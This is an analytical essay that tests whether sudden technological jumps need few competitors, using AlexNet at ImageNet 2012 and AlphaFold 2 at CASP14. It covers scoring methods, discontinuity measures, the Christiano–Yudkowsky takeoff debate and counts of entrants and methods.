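# ImageNet 2012 and CASP14 as tests of whether technological jumps need few competitors

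## The two contests and the claim they test

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) was a yearly image recognition contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest in computing the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and has taken place every two years since 1994. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut the best error rate in ILSVRC from about 26% to about 16%. In 2020 a program called AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, the fourteenth round, with accuracy often close to that of laboratory measurement.

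The ImageNet 2012 and CASP14 results bear on the claim that sudden jumps in technology come mainly where few people compete, or where one project spends far more than the rest. Several teams competed in each contest, so if the claim is right, two such well-known jumps would be unexpected there. Whether they count against the claim depends a good deal on the details, starting with what the teams had to do and how the organisers scored them.

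### How ILSVRC worked

ImageNet, the collection behind the contest, holds over 14 million photographs. People recruited online sorted them by hand into more than 20,000 categories from WordNet, an existing hierarchy of English nouns. The contest used only part of the collection. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), all teams trained their systems on the same set of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories and faced the same test.

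The organisers describe the contest in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). They withheld the correct labels of the test images, though they later released those for 2010. Each team ran its system on the test images and submitted its guesses, which the organisers scored. Withholding the labels matters because a system that has seen a million labelled photographs can do well on those photographs by something close to memory. Only images with hidden labels show whether it has learned to recognise a strawberry in general.

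The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label is not among a system's five best guesses:

top-5 error = (images whose label is missing from all five guesses) / (all test images)

Each image had one official label, but many images showed several things. With one guess, a system would often lose the point for naming an object that was really present, so the contest allowed five guesses to reduce this problem. Suppose a photograph shows some strawberries next to an apple, and its label is "strawberry". A system that guesses apple, strawberry, fig, lemon, orange gets the image right, because the order of the guesses doesn't matter. A system that guesses apple, fig, lemon, orange, pomegranate still gets it wrong, even though there is an apple in the picture.

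Guessing five of the 1,000 categories at random would give an error of 99.5%. Each percentage point of error represents 1,000 of the 100,000 test images. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, had five untrained people try the task, and their median error was 19%. The contest's organisers trained two annotators on the categories, and the better one had an error of 5.1%. These human figures are imprecise because so few people were tested.

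Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet and entered it in 2012 under the team name SuperVision. It is a convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small learned filters across a whole image, so it can detect a pattern it learned in one corner when the pattern appears in another. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, compared with roughly 26% for the previous year's best system. Later winners lowered the error to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers closed the classification part of the contest.

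### How CASP works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once they are part of the chain, that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can read the sequence of residues cheaply. But finding a single protein's shape in the laboratory needs expensive equipment and can take years, according to *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), CASP's press release announcing the CASP14 result. Researchers have therefore long tried to compute the shape from the sequence.

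In the early 1990s several groups reported successes in predicting protein structures, but it became apparent that some of them might have "predicted" structures they already knew. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were among the assessors of CASP14, describe in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) how John Moult of the University of Maryland and others responded in 1994 by starting CASP. The contest is double-blind, so predictors do not know the true structures and assessors do not know which team each group number represents.

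The targets are proteins whose structure a laboratory is about to solve, or has solved but not yet made public. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure for 2020. The organisers send out the sequences, and teams normally have three weeks to return their models, while fully automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures. For CASP14, laboratories supplied 52 proteins and protein complexes, which the assessors divided into 96 units for scoring because separate parts of one protein can differ greatly in difficulty.

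A CASP target is harder to predict the less it resembles proteins whose structures are known. If the target has a relative of known structure, a team can use the relative as a template and adjust it. Free modelling, CASP's hardest category, is for proteins with no usable template. For these, a team can still use a multiple sequence alignment, a table that lines up the sequences of related proteins so that positions which change together can be found. Two positions that change together are probably in contact in the folded protein, and enough of these contacts begin to determine its shape.

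The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one, looking for the best fit, and checks how far each residue's central carbon atom lies from its true position. It then takes the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues sit about 3.8 ångströms apart) and averages the four:

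GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If a model of a 200-residue protein places 80 residues within 1 ångström, 120 within 2, 160 within 4 and all 200 within 8, the percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, and the score is their average, 70. A model that gets one stretch right and the rest badly wrong still gets some credit for the good stretch, which a simple average of the errors would tend to hide.

According to a rough guide from Lupas and colleagues, a score around 20 means a largely random model, around 50 means the overall arrangement of the chain is right, and around 70 means the arrangement is also accurate locally. Above 80, the details are increasingly correct. A score of 100 is practically out of reach because the experimental structures themselves contain errors, and the assessors and organisers use slightly different thresholds for "as good as experiment". Lupas and colleagues put it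 at 95, although they also describe a median of 92.4 as within the range of experimental structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues use about 90, where the best results of earlier rounds levelled off for the easiest proteins. The number of CASP14 predictions that count as matching experiment depends on which threshold is used.

GDT_TS follows one atom per residue, so it measures the path of the chain but not the positions of the other atoms. A few days after the announcement, the protein crystallographer Helliwell pointed out in *DeepMind and CASP14* that a protein's function depends on where the individual atoms sit, and that predicting bound metals and most other bound molecules remained unsolved.

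AlphaFold 2 came from DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its median score in CASP14 was 92.4, and about two-thirds of its models scored above 90. The assessors, who knew it only as group 427, at first wondered whether the group had cheated. Lupas and colleagues checked this using a membrane protein whose structure nobody could have seen, because they had held X-ray data on it for almost ten years without being able to solve it. They solved it readily with group 427's models.

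CASP scheduled its seventeenth round for 2026, but predictions for single proteins have had little room left to improve. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the organisers' review of the 2024 round, reports a small gain in accuracy between 2020 and 2022 and almost none after that.

### The few-competitors hypothesis

The few-competitors hypothesis is that large jumps in a technology are more likely where few groups compete or one project dominates spending than where many groups compete. The reasoning is that many rivals will find each easy improvement soon after it becomes possible, so progress comes in small steps and nobody gets far ahead.

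The claim grew out of arguments about whether powerful AI would arrive gradually or suddenly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* starts with a 2008 debate between Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky debated the question again in 2021 with Paul Christiano, another AI risk researcher, who leaned towards the gradual view.

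The atomic bomb was the standard example of a sudden jump in these arguments. It fits the hypothesis well, since one wartime project had far more money for the purpose than anyone else. But the bomb also depended on a physical threshold, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky remarks that an almost-critical nuclear pile existed about an hour before the first critical one. The bomb alone therefore cannot show whether the jump came from the lack of competitors or from the physics. Cases with many competitors and no such obvious threshold are more informative, and Yudkowsky already used AlphaFold 2 as an example in the same exchange. Its precursor, an earlier and weaker system of the same kind, was the AlphaFold that DeepMind entered in 2018. In Yudkowsky's view, only the second system was good enough to start replacing other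 ways of finding a protein's structure.

"Many groups compete" can mean that many groups are trying to solve the same problem, by whatever method (a crowded problem), or that many are using the same method on it (a crowded approach). The difference matters for both contests, because a hundred teams may work on a problem while only one or two try the method that wins.

### Measuring a jump in years

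Here, a "jump" is the improvement in a contest's best result over the previous round's best, and the winning margin is the gap between first and second place in the same round. Suppose the best score rises from 60 to 80, a jump of 20 points. If the runner-up has 78, the winning margin is 2 points and the whole field seems to have improved together. If the runner-up has 61, the margin is 19 points and one team made nearly all of the jump.

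Neither number tells us whether the improvement was surprising. For that we need the baseline trend, the earlier rate of progress against which a jump is measured. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases that the group went on extending until 2020, turns the comparison into years. A discontinuity is progress well ahead of the earlier trend, and its size is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrived early:

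discontinuity = (new value − last value) / (earlier progress per year) − (years since the last value)

In AI Impacts' example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100.

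By the same calculation, an impressive jump can look ordinary. Suppose the contest above takes place every two years and scores had been rising by 10 points a round, or 5 a year. The 20-point jump is then four years of progress in two, a discontinuity of two years, which is far below the threshold. AI Impacts calculates a discontinuity of about 7,000 years for nuclear weapons, measured by energy released per weight of explosive, and 19 years for the Empire State Building, measured by the height of the tallest structure. Its series for the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 has no discontinuity above ten years.

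The measured size of a jump depends heavily on the baseline, and choosing one takes judgement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* requires at least two earlier data points and normally treats the trend as a straight line or an exponential, whichever the researcher thinks fits. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only if it clearly breaks with a well-established trend, because a new point can easily miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data. ILSVRC had exactly two rounds before 2012 and CASP had thirteen before AlphaFold 2, so their baselines differ greatly in quality.

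Testing the hypothesis against these contests requires first stating it in a form that a case could contradict, since a loose wording will fit any outcome. The next steps are to count the competitors, note what each could spend, and measure each jump against its baseline trend. Tracing the winning methods back to their precursors then shows how many groups were using the winning approach, which may be far fewer than were working on the problem. The "field" also needs a boundary, and it is easy to draw one so narrow that any winner appears to have had no competitors. Finally, weighing the evidence has to account for selection, because people chose ImageNet 2012 and CASP14 as cases after seeing that progress had jumped there.

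## Stating the hypothesis so that a case can count against it

The few-competitors hypothesis has no official wording, but Christiano came closest to giving it one in his written debate with Yudkowsky between September and November 2021. Some of his versions count groups, while others count people, money, or one project's share of the money, so a contest could contradict one version and fit another.

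### What Christiano claimed

Christiano's clearest statement is in his November 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky. If many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, he is surprised to see a giant jump, and he doesn't expect most of the progress to come from such jumps. He adds that if a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will generally be working on it. He says explicitly that both claims describe what typically happens, not what always happens.

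Only the part about steady progress concerns jumps. The part about money predicts which fields will attract many competitors. Christiano needed it because his subject was advanced AI, which he expected to attract enormous investment well before it became powerful. For a past contest, we can count the entrants instead of estimating their number from the money at stake. The condition that progress has been steady and slow matters because, if a field's results had already been jumping, another jump would not be surprising, however many people worked in it.

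Christiano named three things that affect how likely a jump is: how fast earlier progress was, how many people worked on the earlier projects and how directly they aimed at the measure in question, and the same two facts about the new project. As these change, a jump "becomes continuously less likely", but its probability never reaches zero.

Since crowding is a matter of degree, he also ranked some fields from least to most crowded: sample-efficient Atari play (getting a program to learn old video games from very little practice), language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He did not consider even language modelling in 2021 very competitive, since he thought the semiconductor industry was three to four orders of magnitude larger.

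Christiano's ranking puts computer vision in 2014 in the middle. AlexNet came two years earlier, and he would presumably place the field somewhat further back in 2012, since he placed it much further along by 2021. A jump at ILSVRC in 2012 would therefore be mildly surprising on his ranking, but it would not come close to refuting the hypothesis. The ranking does not include protein structure prediction.

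In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a September 2021 conversation that included the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, Christiano called AlexNet the leading example of a deep learning innovation that arrived as a prototype and changed people's views very fast. He thought later innovations had been bigger but much less surprising. He added that big jumps turn up in areas where few people work, and that image recognition had by then become a long slog. However, researchers may change their minds quickly because a method they had written off has won, even if the winning score is close to the trend. The remark therefore doesn't settle whether Christiano regarded the 2012 result as a discontinuity.

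### Yudkowsky's reply

Christiano had already argued for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, in which he asked people who disagreed for their best historical examples of sudden success. *Yudkowsky and Christiano* opens with Yudkowsky's reply, written in September 2021, two months before the statement above. His examples were human evolution from ape-like ancestors, fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and AlphaFold 2.

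In his account, AlphaFold 2 shocked protein researchers by far exceeding their expectations, even though the first AlphaFold had already shocked them. He supposed that most of its ingredients had precedents scattered around the AI field, but the rest of the field lacked DeepMind's ability to combine so many of them in one complicated system without an example to copy. If that is right, one group can have a skill that nobody else has, even when many groups are working on the same problem.

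He also argued that many technologies start as odd prototypes inside big fields, close to but outside the areas that get most of the investment. Many people were spending money on machines for travel when the Wright brothers built their airplane. Companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's hardware was trying to build a similar system.

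Yudkowsky's main complaint was about reference classes, the sets of past cases on which people base their expectations. He accused the essay of treating smooth progress as the default and finding a reason to put each awkward case in some other class, while always putting competitive manufacturing industries in the right one. The complaint has some merit, as Christiano's response to AlphaFold 2 later in the same conversation shows. He said he didn't know what the program was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was fairly small. But if the claim is about crowded problems, the number of people working on them matters most. Excusing a jump because the result had little commercial value would also excuse jumps in any contest that people enter mainly for scientific prestige.

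Christiano complained in turn that Yudkowsky's view seemed to allow almost any outcome and so could never be proved wrong. He repeatedly offered to bet on any question Yudkowsky chose. They had trouble finding a question, but in November they worked through one new case in some detail.

The case was EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, or about two hours. An earlier DeepMind program, MuZero, had trained on 200 million frames, 2,000 times as many, and Yudkowsky suggested that the new result, if true, falsified Christiano's view. But MuZero had also reached a higher level of play. The writer Gwern estimated the like-for-like gain at about fourfold, though Christiano suspected it was somewhat more. Christiano guessed that the field had gained fourfold and then twofold in the two preceding years, so another fourfold gain was roughly in line with that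 trend. DeepMind also had a similar result of its own, which it published just afterwards, and had not cared much about this measure. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain did not challenge Christiano's view, and he conceded the point at the end of the month, although nobody had established the exact size of the gain.

Yudkowsky had suggested a refutation before anyone knew how large the improvement was, what the earlier trend had been, or how hard others had been trying.

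### Three versions of the claim

The conversations contain at least three claims that are easy to run together.

Under the few-competitors version of the hypothesis, a large discontinuity is unlikely in a contest with many serious, independent entrants, whatever their budgets. A contest among fifty university groups with a few students each would qualify.

The little-effort version concerns how much work and money have gone into a problem in total. Christiano said in September that it is easier to improve things on which people haven't spent much, and his main example was Go. According to his figures in Christiano and colleagues, Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year (Elo is a standard scale of playing strength), and AlphaGo's successor stood about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, a discontinuity of 11 years, which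 he later rounded to 10. He accepted that this was a sizeable jump and explained it by saying that Go had received extremely little investment, with individual programmers setting the records until a large laboratory took an interest. The number of programmers hardly matters to this explanation. On this version, a large discontinuity is unlikely only where people have already put in years of heavy work.

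The concentrated-spending version says that a large discontinuity is unlikely to come from a team that spent about as much as its rivals, but may well come from one that outspent all of them together, even in a crowded field. Christiano's example is the atomic bomb. He thought it no coincidence that the bomb came from a country that was, as he first put it, practically outspending the rest of the world on weapons. He then corrected himself: the United States accounted for only about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and the Manhattan Project for a couple of per cent. The project therefore dominated its field if the field was nuclear weapons, but not if it was munitions. How to define a field is a separate dispute, but it clearly affects even the example that best fits the hypothesis.

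The versions come apart when we imagine the same large jump in different contests:

| Where the jump happens | Few competitors | Little total effort | Concentrated spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty small groups with similar, modest budgets | Counts against | Fits | Counts against |
| Two large companies spending heavily and about equally | Fits | Counts against | Counts against |
| Fifty groups and heavy spending, most of it by one group | Counts against | Counts against | Fits |
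| Fifty groups and heavy spending, evenly spread | Counts against | Counts against | Counts against |

Only the last kind of case contradicts every version. With any of the others, a defender who can choose a version afterwards can always find one that fits, which is what Yudkowsky was complaining about. The few-competitors hypothesis as defined earlier combines the few-competitors and concentrated-spending versions, so a case contradicts it if there were many groups and none dominated spending. Low total effort is a separate excuse, and anyone who wants to use it should say beforehand how much effort would be enough.

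None of the versions rules out a jump, so a jump counts against the hypothesis only if it was less probable on the hypothesis than on some alternative. Suppose the hypothesis gives a jump in a crowded contest a probability of 10%, while a rival view, on which the number of competitors doesn't matter, gives it 20%. Seeing the jump then doubles the odds in favour of the rival. Someone who thought the hypothesis three times as likely as the rival should now think it one and a half times as likely. Christiano made much the same point in Christiano and Yudkowsky. Critics cannot gain much by citing isolated events to which he would have given a 10% chance, unless they are willing to give such events a higher chance and to accept that their view loses support whenever no such event happens. How often jumps occur therefore matters too.

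### Why competitors might make progress smoother

Christiano's main reason was that people find the easy gains early. A single project can improve enormously overnight, for instance by adopting a standard trick it had been missing. The best result in the world seldom improves this way, because one of the leading projects is probably using the trick already. This suggests checking whether combining two published methods would have beaten a field's record. If so, the field had not used up its easy gains. Christiano believed this was true of the Atari benchmark, and took it as a sign that few people had been trying.

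He also appealed to the law of large numbers. Suppose that a year's progress is the sum of k independent improvements, each with an average size μ and a standard deviation σ. The total has an average of kμ and a standard deviation of σ√k, so the typical fluctuation relative to the total is

(σ / μ) / √k

If σ equals μ, four improvements a year give a fluctuation of 50%, and 400 give 5%. This calculation assumes that the improvements add up, which they do when groups publish their methods and build on one another's work between rounds. If every group keeps its improvements to itself, the best score depends on how much one group has collected, and the total number of improvements in the field is a poor predictor of it.

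A further reason, given in a reply below the November conversation, is that most new approaches start out worse than the old ones. In a small field, nobody pays attention to a new approach until it overtakes the old one, so the result looks sudden. In a large field, people notice it earlier and begin to invest, so an observer can watch the gap in performance narrow and estimate when it will close. The reply allows for an exception when a big private project works for a long time, says little, and then announces a finished system. Outsiders then see a jump even though progress inside the project was gradual.

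In all of these arguments, competition makes progress smooth. Another commenter thought the causation goes mostly the other way. When a problem offers many small, worthwhile improvements, many people can contribute and have a reason to join. Most people stay away from a problem that can advance only by a few large steps, because few are able to take them. Crowded fields would then progress smoothly because crowds are drawn to problems that allow small improvements, and adding competitors would do little to smooth progress on a problem that advances in large steps.

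The difference matters a great deal if you think competition prevents jumps, but hardly at all if you only want to predict where jumps will happen, since a crowd is a sign of smooth progress either way. A contest may help separate the two explanations, because prestige, a free dataset or a fixed date can draw people to a problem largely independently of how easy the next small gain is.

Both explanations may be partly right. A third commenter proposed describing a field by two numbers, the lumpiness of the available discoveries and the total effort going into finding them. More effort makes progress smoother at any given lumpiness, but there may still be jumps if the discoveries are lumpy enough.

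### A toy calculation

A small model shows how much depends on the lumpiness. Suppose that n teams enter one round of a contest, and that their scores are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected winning margin, in standard deviations, is

expected margin = n ∫ Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ [1 − Φ(x)] dx

where Φ(x) is the probability that a given team scores below x. The expression under the integral, multiplied by n, is the probability that exactly one team is above the level x, and the integral adds this up over all levels.

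| | 10 teams | 100 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Expected best score (standard deviations above average) | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| Expected second-best score | 1.00 | 2.15 |
| Expected winning margin | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Chance of a margin above 1 standard deviation | 15% | 5% |
| Chance of a margin above 2 standard deviations | 1.1% | 0.12% |

The expected margin shrinks as teams join, as the hypothesis requires, but ten times as many teams reduce it by only a third. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the expected margin falls from 2.7 points to 1.8. Competition has a much stronger effect on how often extreme results occur. A margin above two standard deviations goes from about one round in 90 to one in 800. This is roughly the pattern Christiano described, in which big leads become steadily rarer but never impossible.

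In the table, the expected best score rises by almost a full standard deviation when the number of teams goes from 10 to 100. A contest that suddenly becomes popular can therefore show a jump over the previous round because more teams entered, but the winning margin will then be small.

Now suppose that the scores follow a Pareto distribution, which has a much heavier upper tail. It is a common model for things like personal wealth, where the largest values dwarf the typical ones. The probability that a team's result exceeds x is

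P(result > x) = (m / x)ᵃ

where m is the smallest possible result and a smaller a means a heavier tail. For any a above 1, the expected ratio of the best result to the second best is

a / (a − 1)

and n does not appear in it. If a is 2, the winner's result is on average twice the runner-up's, and there is a one-in-four chance that it is at least double, with ten teams or with a thousand. The reason is that a Pareto distribution looks the same from any height. Once we know the second-best result, the winner's is just a draw from the part of the distribution above it, and that part has the same shape as the whole, only stretched. More teams push the second-best result up, and they push the best up in proportion. The absolute gap even grows, from about 2.8 times m with 10 teams to about 8.9 times m with 100.

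Contest scores cannot follow this distribution, because an error rate cannot fall below zero and GDT_TS cannot exceed 100. But an underlying quantity might, such as the factor by which a team reduces error. A ratio of 2 would then mean that the winner makes half as many errors as the runner-up.

Both calculations also assume that all the teams draw from the same distribution. Suppose instead that 99 teams use an established method and one team uses a new method whose average result is 5 standard deviations higher. That team can expect to lead the best of the others by about 2.5 standard deviations. If another 900 teams join with the established method, the expected lead falls only to about 1.8. A few rivals using the new method would do far more to close the gap. In this example, only one team uses the winning approach even though many are working on the problem.

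### What the hypothesis has to assume

Competition can make large jumps rare only if the results don't have a heavy tail. Many modest improvements must be available, and no single idea or combination of ideas can be worth more than all the others. A large number of competitors is at most weak evidence of this, and only if the reverse explanation is right that competitors gather where small gains are plentiful.

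The groups also have to be trying similar approaches, or learning from one another quickly. A commenter on the November conversation pointed out that people in a field could work as hard as physically possible and still pursue many different approaches. A researcher may then have good reasons for confidence in her own approach, based on experience she can't easily convey to colleagues or investors. A hundred groups pursuing a hundred different approaches compete for the same prize without using up one another's easy gains.

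For a case to count against the hypothesis, its defenders must define the field and how many competitors count as "many" before looking at the result. If the hypothesis is right, then where many groups have aimed at the same score for several rounds, published their methods, and had broadly similar resources, the best result should rarely be ten or more years ahead of its trend, and one group should rarely get far ahead of all the others. Jumps must also be rarer in such fields than where few groups compete. ImageNet 2012 and CASP14 can provide direct evidence only about fields with many groups.

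## Counting the competitors and what each could spend

Each contest can test the few-competitors hypothesis only if it had many competitors. CASP14 did by almost any count, but only six teams entered the ILSVRC 2012 classification task that AlexNet won.

### Entrants in ILSVRC

In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers list every team that took part from 2010 to 2014. Entries outnumber teams because a team could submit several versions of its system. Berg, Li and Deng (2010) report 35 entries for the first year in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010*. The later entry counts below are tallies from the result lists in ImageNet (2012), *Results of ILSVRC2013* (ImageNet, 2013) and ImageNet's list for 2014.

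| Year | Teams in classification | Entries in classification |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 35 |
| 2011 | 4 | – |
| 2012 | 6 | 16 |
| 2013 | 18 | 59 |
| 2014 | 22 | 69 |

Another three teams in 2014 competed only in a separate track that allowed outside training data, which brings that year's total to 25.

The contest had shrunk before AlexNet arrived, and few teams stayed in it. Only two laboratories, one at the University of Tokyo and one at Xerox's research centre in Europe, entered all of the first three rounds. The team led by the electronics company NEC won in 2010 and entered neither of the next two. So ILSVRC in 2012 hardly resembles a field in which many groups have aimed at the same score for several rounds. The organisers seem to have doubted its future. Deng, Berg and colleagues (2012) end their workshop slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, with the question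 of whether to hold the contest in 2013.

The contest ran again in 2013, and the number of classification teams tripled. Across all tasks, 24 teams took part, more than in the three earlier rounds combined. People who remember ImageNet as a crowded contest are probably thinking of these later years, when teams were following AlexNet's method. This fits the reverse explanation, in which people join a problem once it offers many small, worthwhile improvements. The 2013 teams described improvements of this kind, such as using more filters, taking extra crops of each photograph, or averaging over several networks.

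Many more groups worked on image recognition than entered the contest. Deng and colleagues counted 107 registrations in 2012 but only 30 submissions across that year's three tasks, and by then ImageNet had more than 400 citations. Even if a typical group had written four of the citing papers, about a hundred groups would have cited it. Many researchers also worked on other collections of photographs, and an older contest, PASCAL VOC, had been running since 2005 with far fewer categories.

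But a group that cites a dataset may not be trying to lower the top-5 error on 1,000 categories. Christiano's test included how directly the earlier projects aimed at the measure in question, and by that test most of these groups barely count as competitors. Some of the registered groups may have tried the task, done poorly and not reported the result. They would have been real competitors, but nobody knows how many there were. AlexNet therefore had at least five competitors and perhaps several dozen, depending on how loosely we define competing.

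### Entrants in CASP

CASP has much larger numbers, which the Protein Structure Prediction Center at the University of California, Davis, collects for each round. The 2018 figures come from the Center's *CASP13 in numbers* and the 2020 figures from its *CASP14 in numbers* (2020).

| | CASP13 (2018) | CASP14 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups registered | 217 | 220 |
| of these, automatic servers | 87 | 82 |
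| Groups predicting tertiary structure | 107 | 149 |
| of these, automatic servers | 39 | 47 |

Of the 220 groups in CASP14, 149 predicted tertiary structure, the three-dimensional shape of a single protein chain. AlphaFold 2 excelled at this task, so 149 is the relevant count of competitors. The other groups worked only on related tasks, such as predicting how several chains fit together or estimating the accuracy of a given model.

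Even 149 overstates the number of competitors, because a "group" in CASP is a registered method and a laboratory may register several. A laboratory can enter both an automatic server and a group of people, and some run more than one server. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *Summary of prediction receiving status for servers at Prediction Center* lists two servers with the name Baker, three with Bhattacharya and three with FALCON.

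Kryshtafovych (2020), in *CASP14 data and statistics*, gives the totals behind the names: about 100 research centres and about 350 people in 19 countries. In all, 215 groups submitted something, so the average centre had about two methods and three or four people. The ratio was similar two years earlier, when 98 research groups tested 185 methods. If the centres that predicted tertiary structure also entered about two methods each, there were

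149 × 100 / 215 ≈ 70

of them. That is less than half the headline number, but still more than ten times as many as the teams in ILSVRC's classification task in 2012.

### From names to independent methods

Two laboratories can have different names, staff and funding and still do nearly the same thing. To count independent methods, we can first merge the entries that come from one laboratory, then choose the step of the method that does most of the work, and merge the teams that perform that step in the same way. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of teams using each method, the effective number of methods is

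N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Ecologists use the same formula to count species. Six teams using six different methods give N = 6, but if five of them use the same method, N falls to 1.4.

The 11 ILSVRC teams in 2010 used a wide range of methods. Berg and colleagues ranked five of the teams by learning method, and ImageNet's list of entries briefly describes the rest. Three teams fed fairly ordinary summaries of image patches into a standard classifier, two looked for the most similar training images, and the other six each used a different method. This rough grouping gives an N of about 6.4. Most of that variety was of little use, though, since only NEC and Xerox had an error below 40%.

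By 2012, all five of AlexNet's competitors had converged on Fisher vectors, which summarise an image's small patches as one very long list of numbers. Xerox had won with them in 2011, and the Amsterdam team wrote that it was extending the previous winners' approach. One Xerox researcher, Florent Perronnin, was a member of two of the five teams. The three best rivals finished within one percentage point of one another, at 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%, as we would expect from such similar systems. With five teams on Fisher vectors and one on a convolutional network, N is 1.4.

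The count depends on which step we treat as central. Three of the five teams passed their Fisher vectors to support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, while Tokyo used a different classifier and one of Perronnin's teams chose the category with the nearest average. If we count these as separate methods, N rises to 3. Choosing whichever step the eventual winner changed would make every winner look unique. The grouping that Berg and colleagues used is safer because they drew it up two years before AlexNet, and it covers both the image description and the classifier. It gives about three independent methods in 2012.

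The many new teams in 2013 added almost no variety in method. One team from Berkeley entered a reproduction of AlexNet, and several others started from it and changed the details. Between 14 and 16 of the 18 teams appear to have used convolutional networks, which puts N between about 1.3 and 1.6.

No comparable list assigns every CASP14 group to a method. The best guide is *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, in which Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who works on protein structure prediction, describes the standard approach at the time. A group built a multiple sequence alignment, reduced it to statistics about which pairs of positions change together, and used a neural network to convert those statistics into distances between residues. A separate program then searched for a structure that fitted the distances. The first AlphaFold had worked this way in 2018, and DeepMind described it well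 enough for many groups to reproduce the results right away. AlphaFold 2 used the alignment directly instead of the summary statistics.

Methods had also been spreading quickly before that. *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13* reports that in the related task of predicting which residues touch, the best group of 2016 would have finished below the top third in 2018, when deep neural networks dominated the leading places.

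We can still put a rough upper limit on N. Suppose half of the 70 or so laboratories used the standard approach and each of the other 35 had a method entirely its own. N would then be about 4. The second assumption is very generous, so the true figure is probably lower, unless the standard approach was much less common than AlQuraishi's account suggests. Among the leading groups, N may have been close to 2, counting AlphaFold 2 as one approach and all variants of the standard approach as the other. AlQuraishi also notes that the top groups in CASP, particularly those of David Baker and Yang Zhang, usually performed about equally well.

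By methods, then, the two contests look much more alike than they do by names. This matters for the toy calculation in which every team's score was an independent draw from a bell curve. If teams share a method, their scores rise and fall together, depending on how good the method is. Let ρ be the correlation between any two teams' scores. The distance by which the best team can expect to beat the average team is then

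expected distance = √(1 − ρ) × (the distance for independent teams)

For 100 independent teams, the distance was 2.51 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.75 halves it to about 1.25, less than the 1.54 expected for ten independent teams. So a hundred teams that share one method may explore less than ten teams that each use a different one.

Groups that share a method still count as separate competitors. The argument that competition smooths progress works best when groups share a method, because they then use up one another's easy gains. Seventy laboratories improving the standard approach should have made its progress steady, and perhaps they did, but they could do little to stop someone from overtaking them with a different approach. As Christiano stated it, the few-competitors hypothesis concerns the number of people working on a problem, and by that measure CASP14 was crowded. Counting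 only the groups that used AlphaFold 2's approach would test a different and weaker hypothesis.

### Staff and hardware in ILSVRC

SuperVision, the Toronto team behind AlexNet, had three members. According to ImageNet, Tokyo had seven, Oxford and the two teams with Xerox members had four each, and Amsterdam had three. Counting Perronnin once, since he was on both teams with Xerox members, 24 people competed in the classification task, and SuperVision's members were an eighth of them. NEC's winning team in 2010 had listed 12 members. Team lists don't show salaries or hours, but they give no reason to think that SuperVision had more money than the others.

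Its hardware was modest too. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained the network on two consumer graphics cards for about a week. The scale on Berg and colleagues' 2010 chart of training times runs to 3,500 processor-hours, or about 20 ordinary processors working for a week. Other teams also knew about graphics cards, and the Amsterdam team had already used one in 2011 to train part of its system for locating objects.

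The 2013 round is better evidence that money was not the obstacle. Matthew Zeiler, the only listed member of the team Clarifai, won with an error of 11.7%. He averaged several networks, each trained for ten days on a single graphics card. Andrew Howard, also working alone, reached 13.6%. Once the method was public, one person with very little hardware could beat AlexNet within a year.

The week on two GPUs covers only the training of the final network. It leaves out the failed attempts and the years the Toronto group spent learning to train such networks. But the rivals' figures leave out the same things, and Fisher vectors also took years to develop. Nothing here suggests that SuperVision spent much more than any one rival, let alone more than all of them combined.

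### Staff and hardware in CASP14

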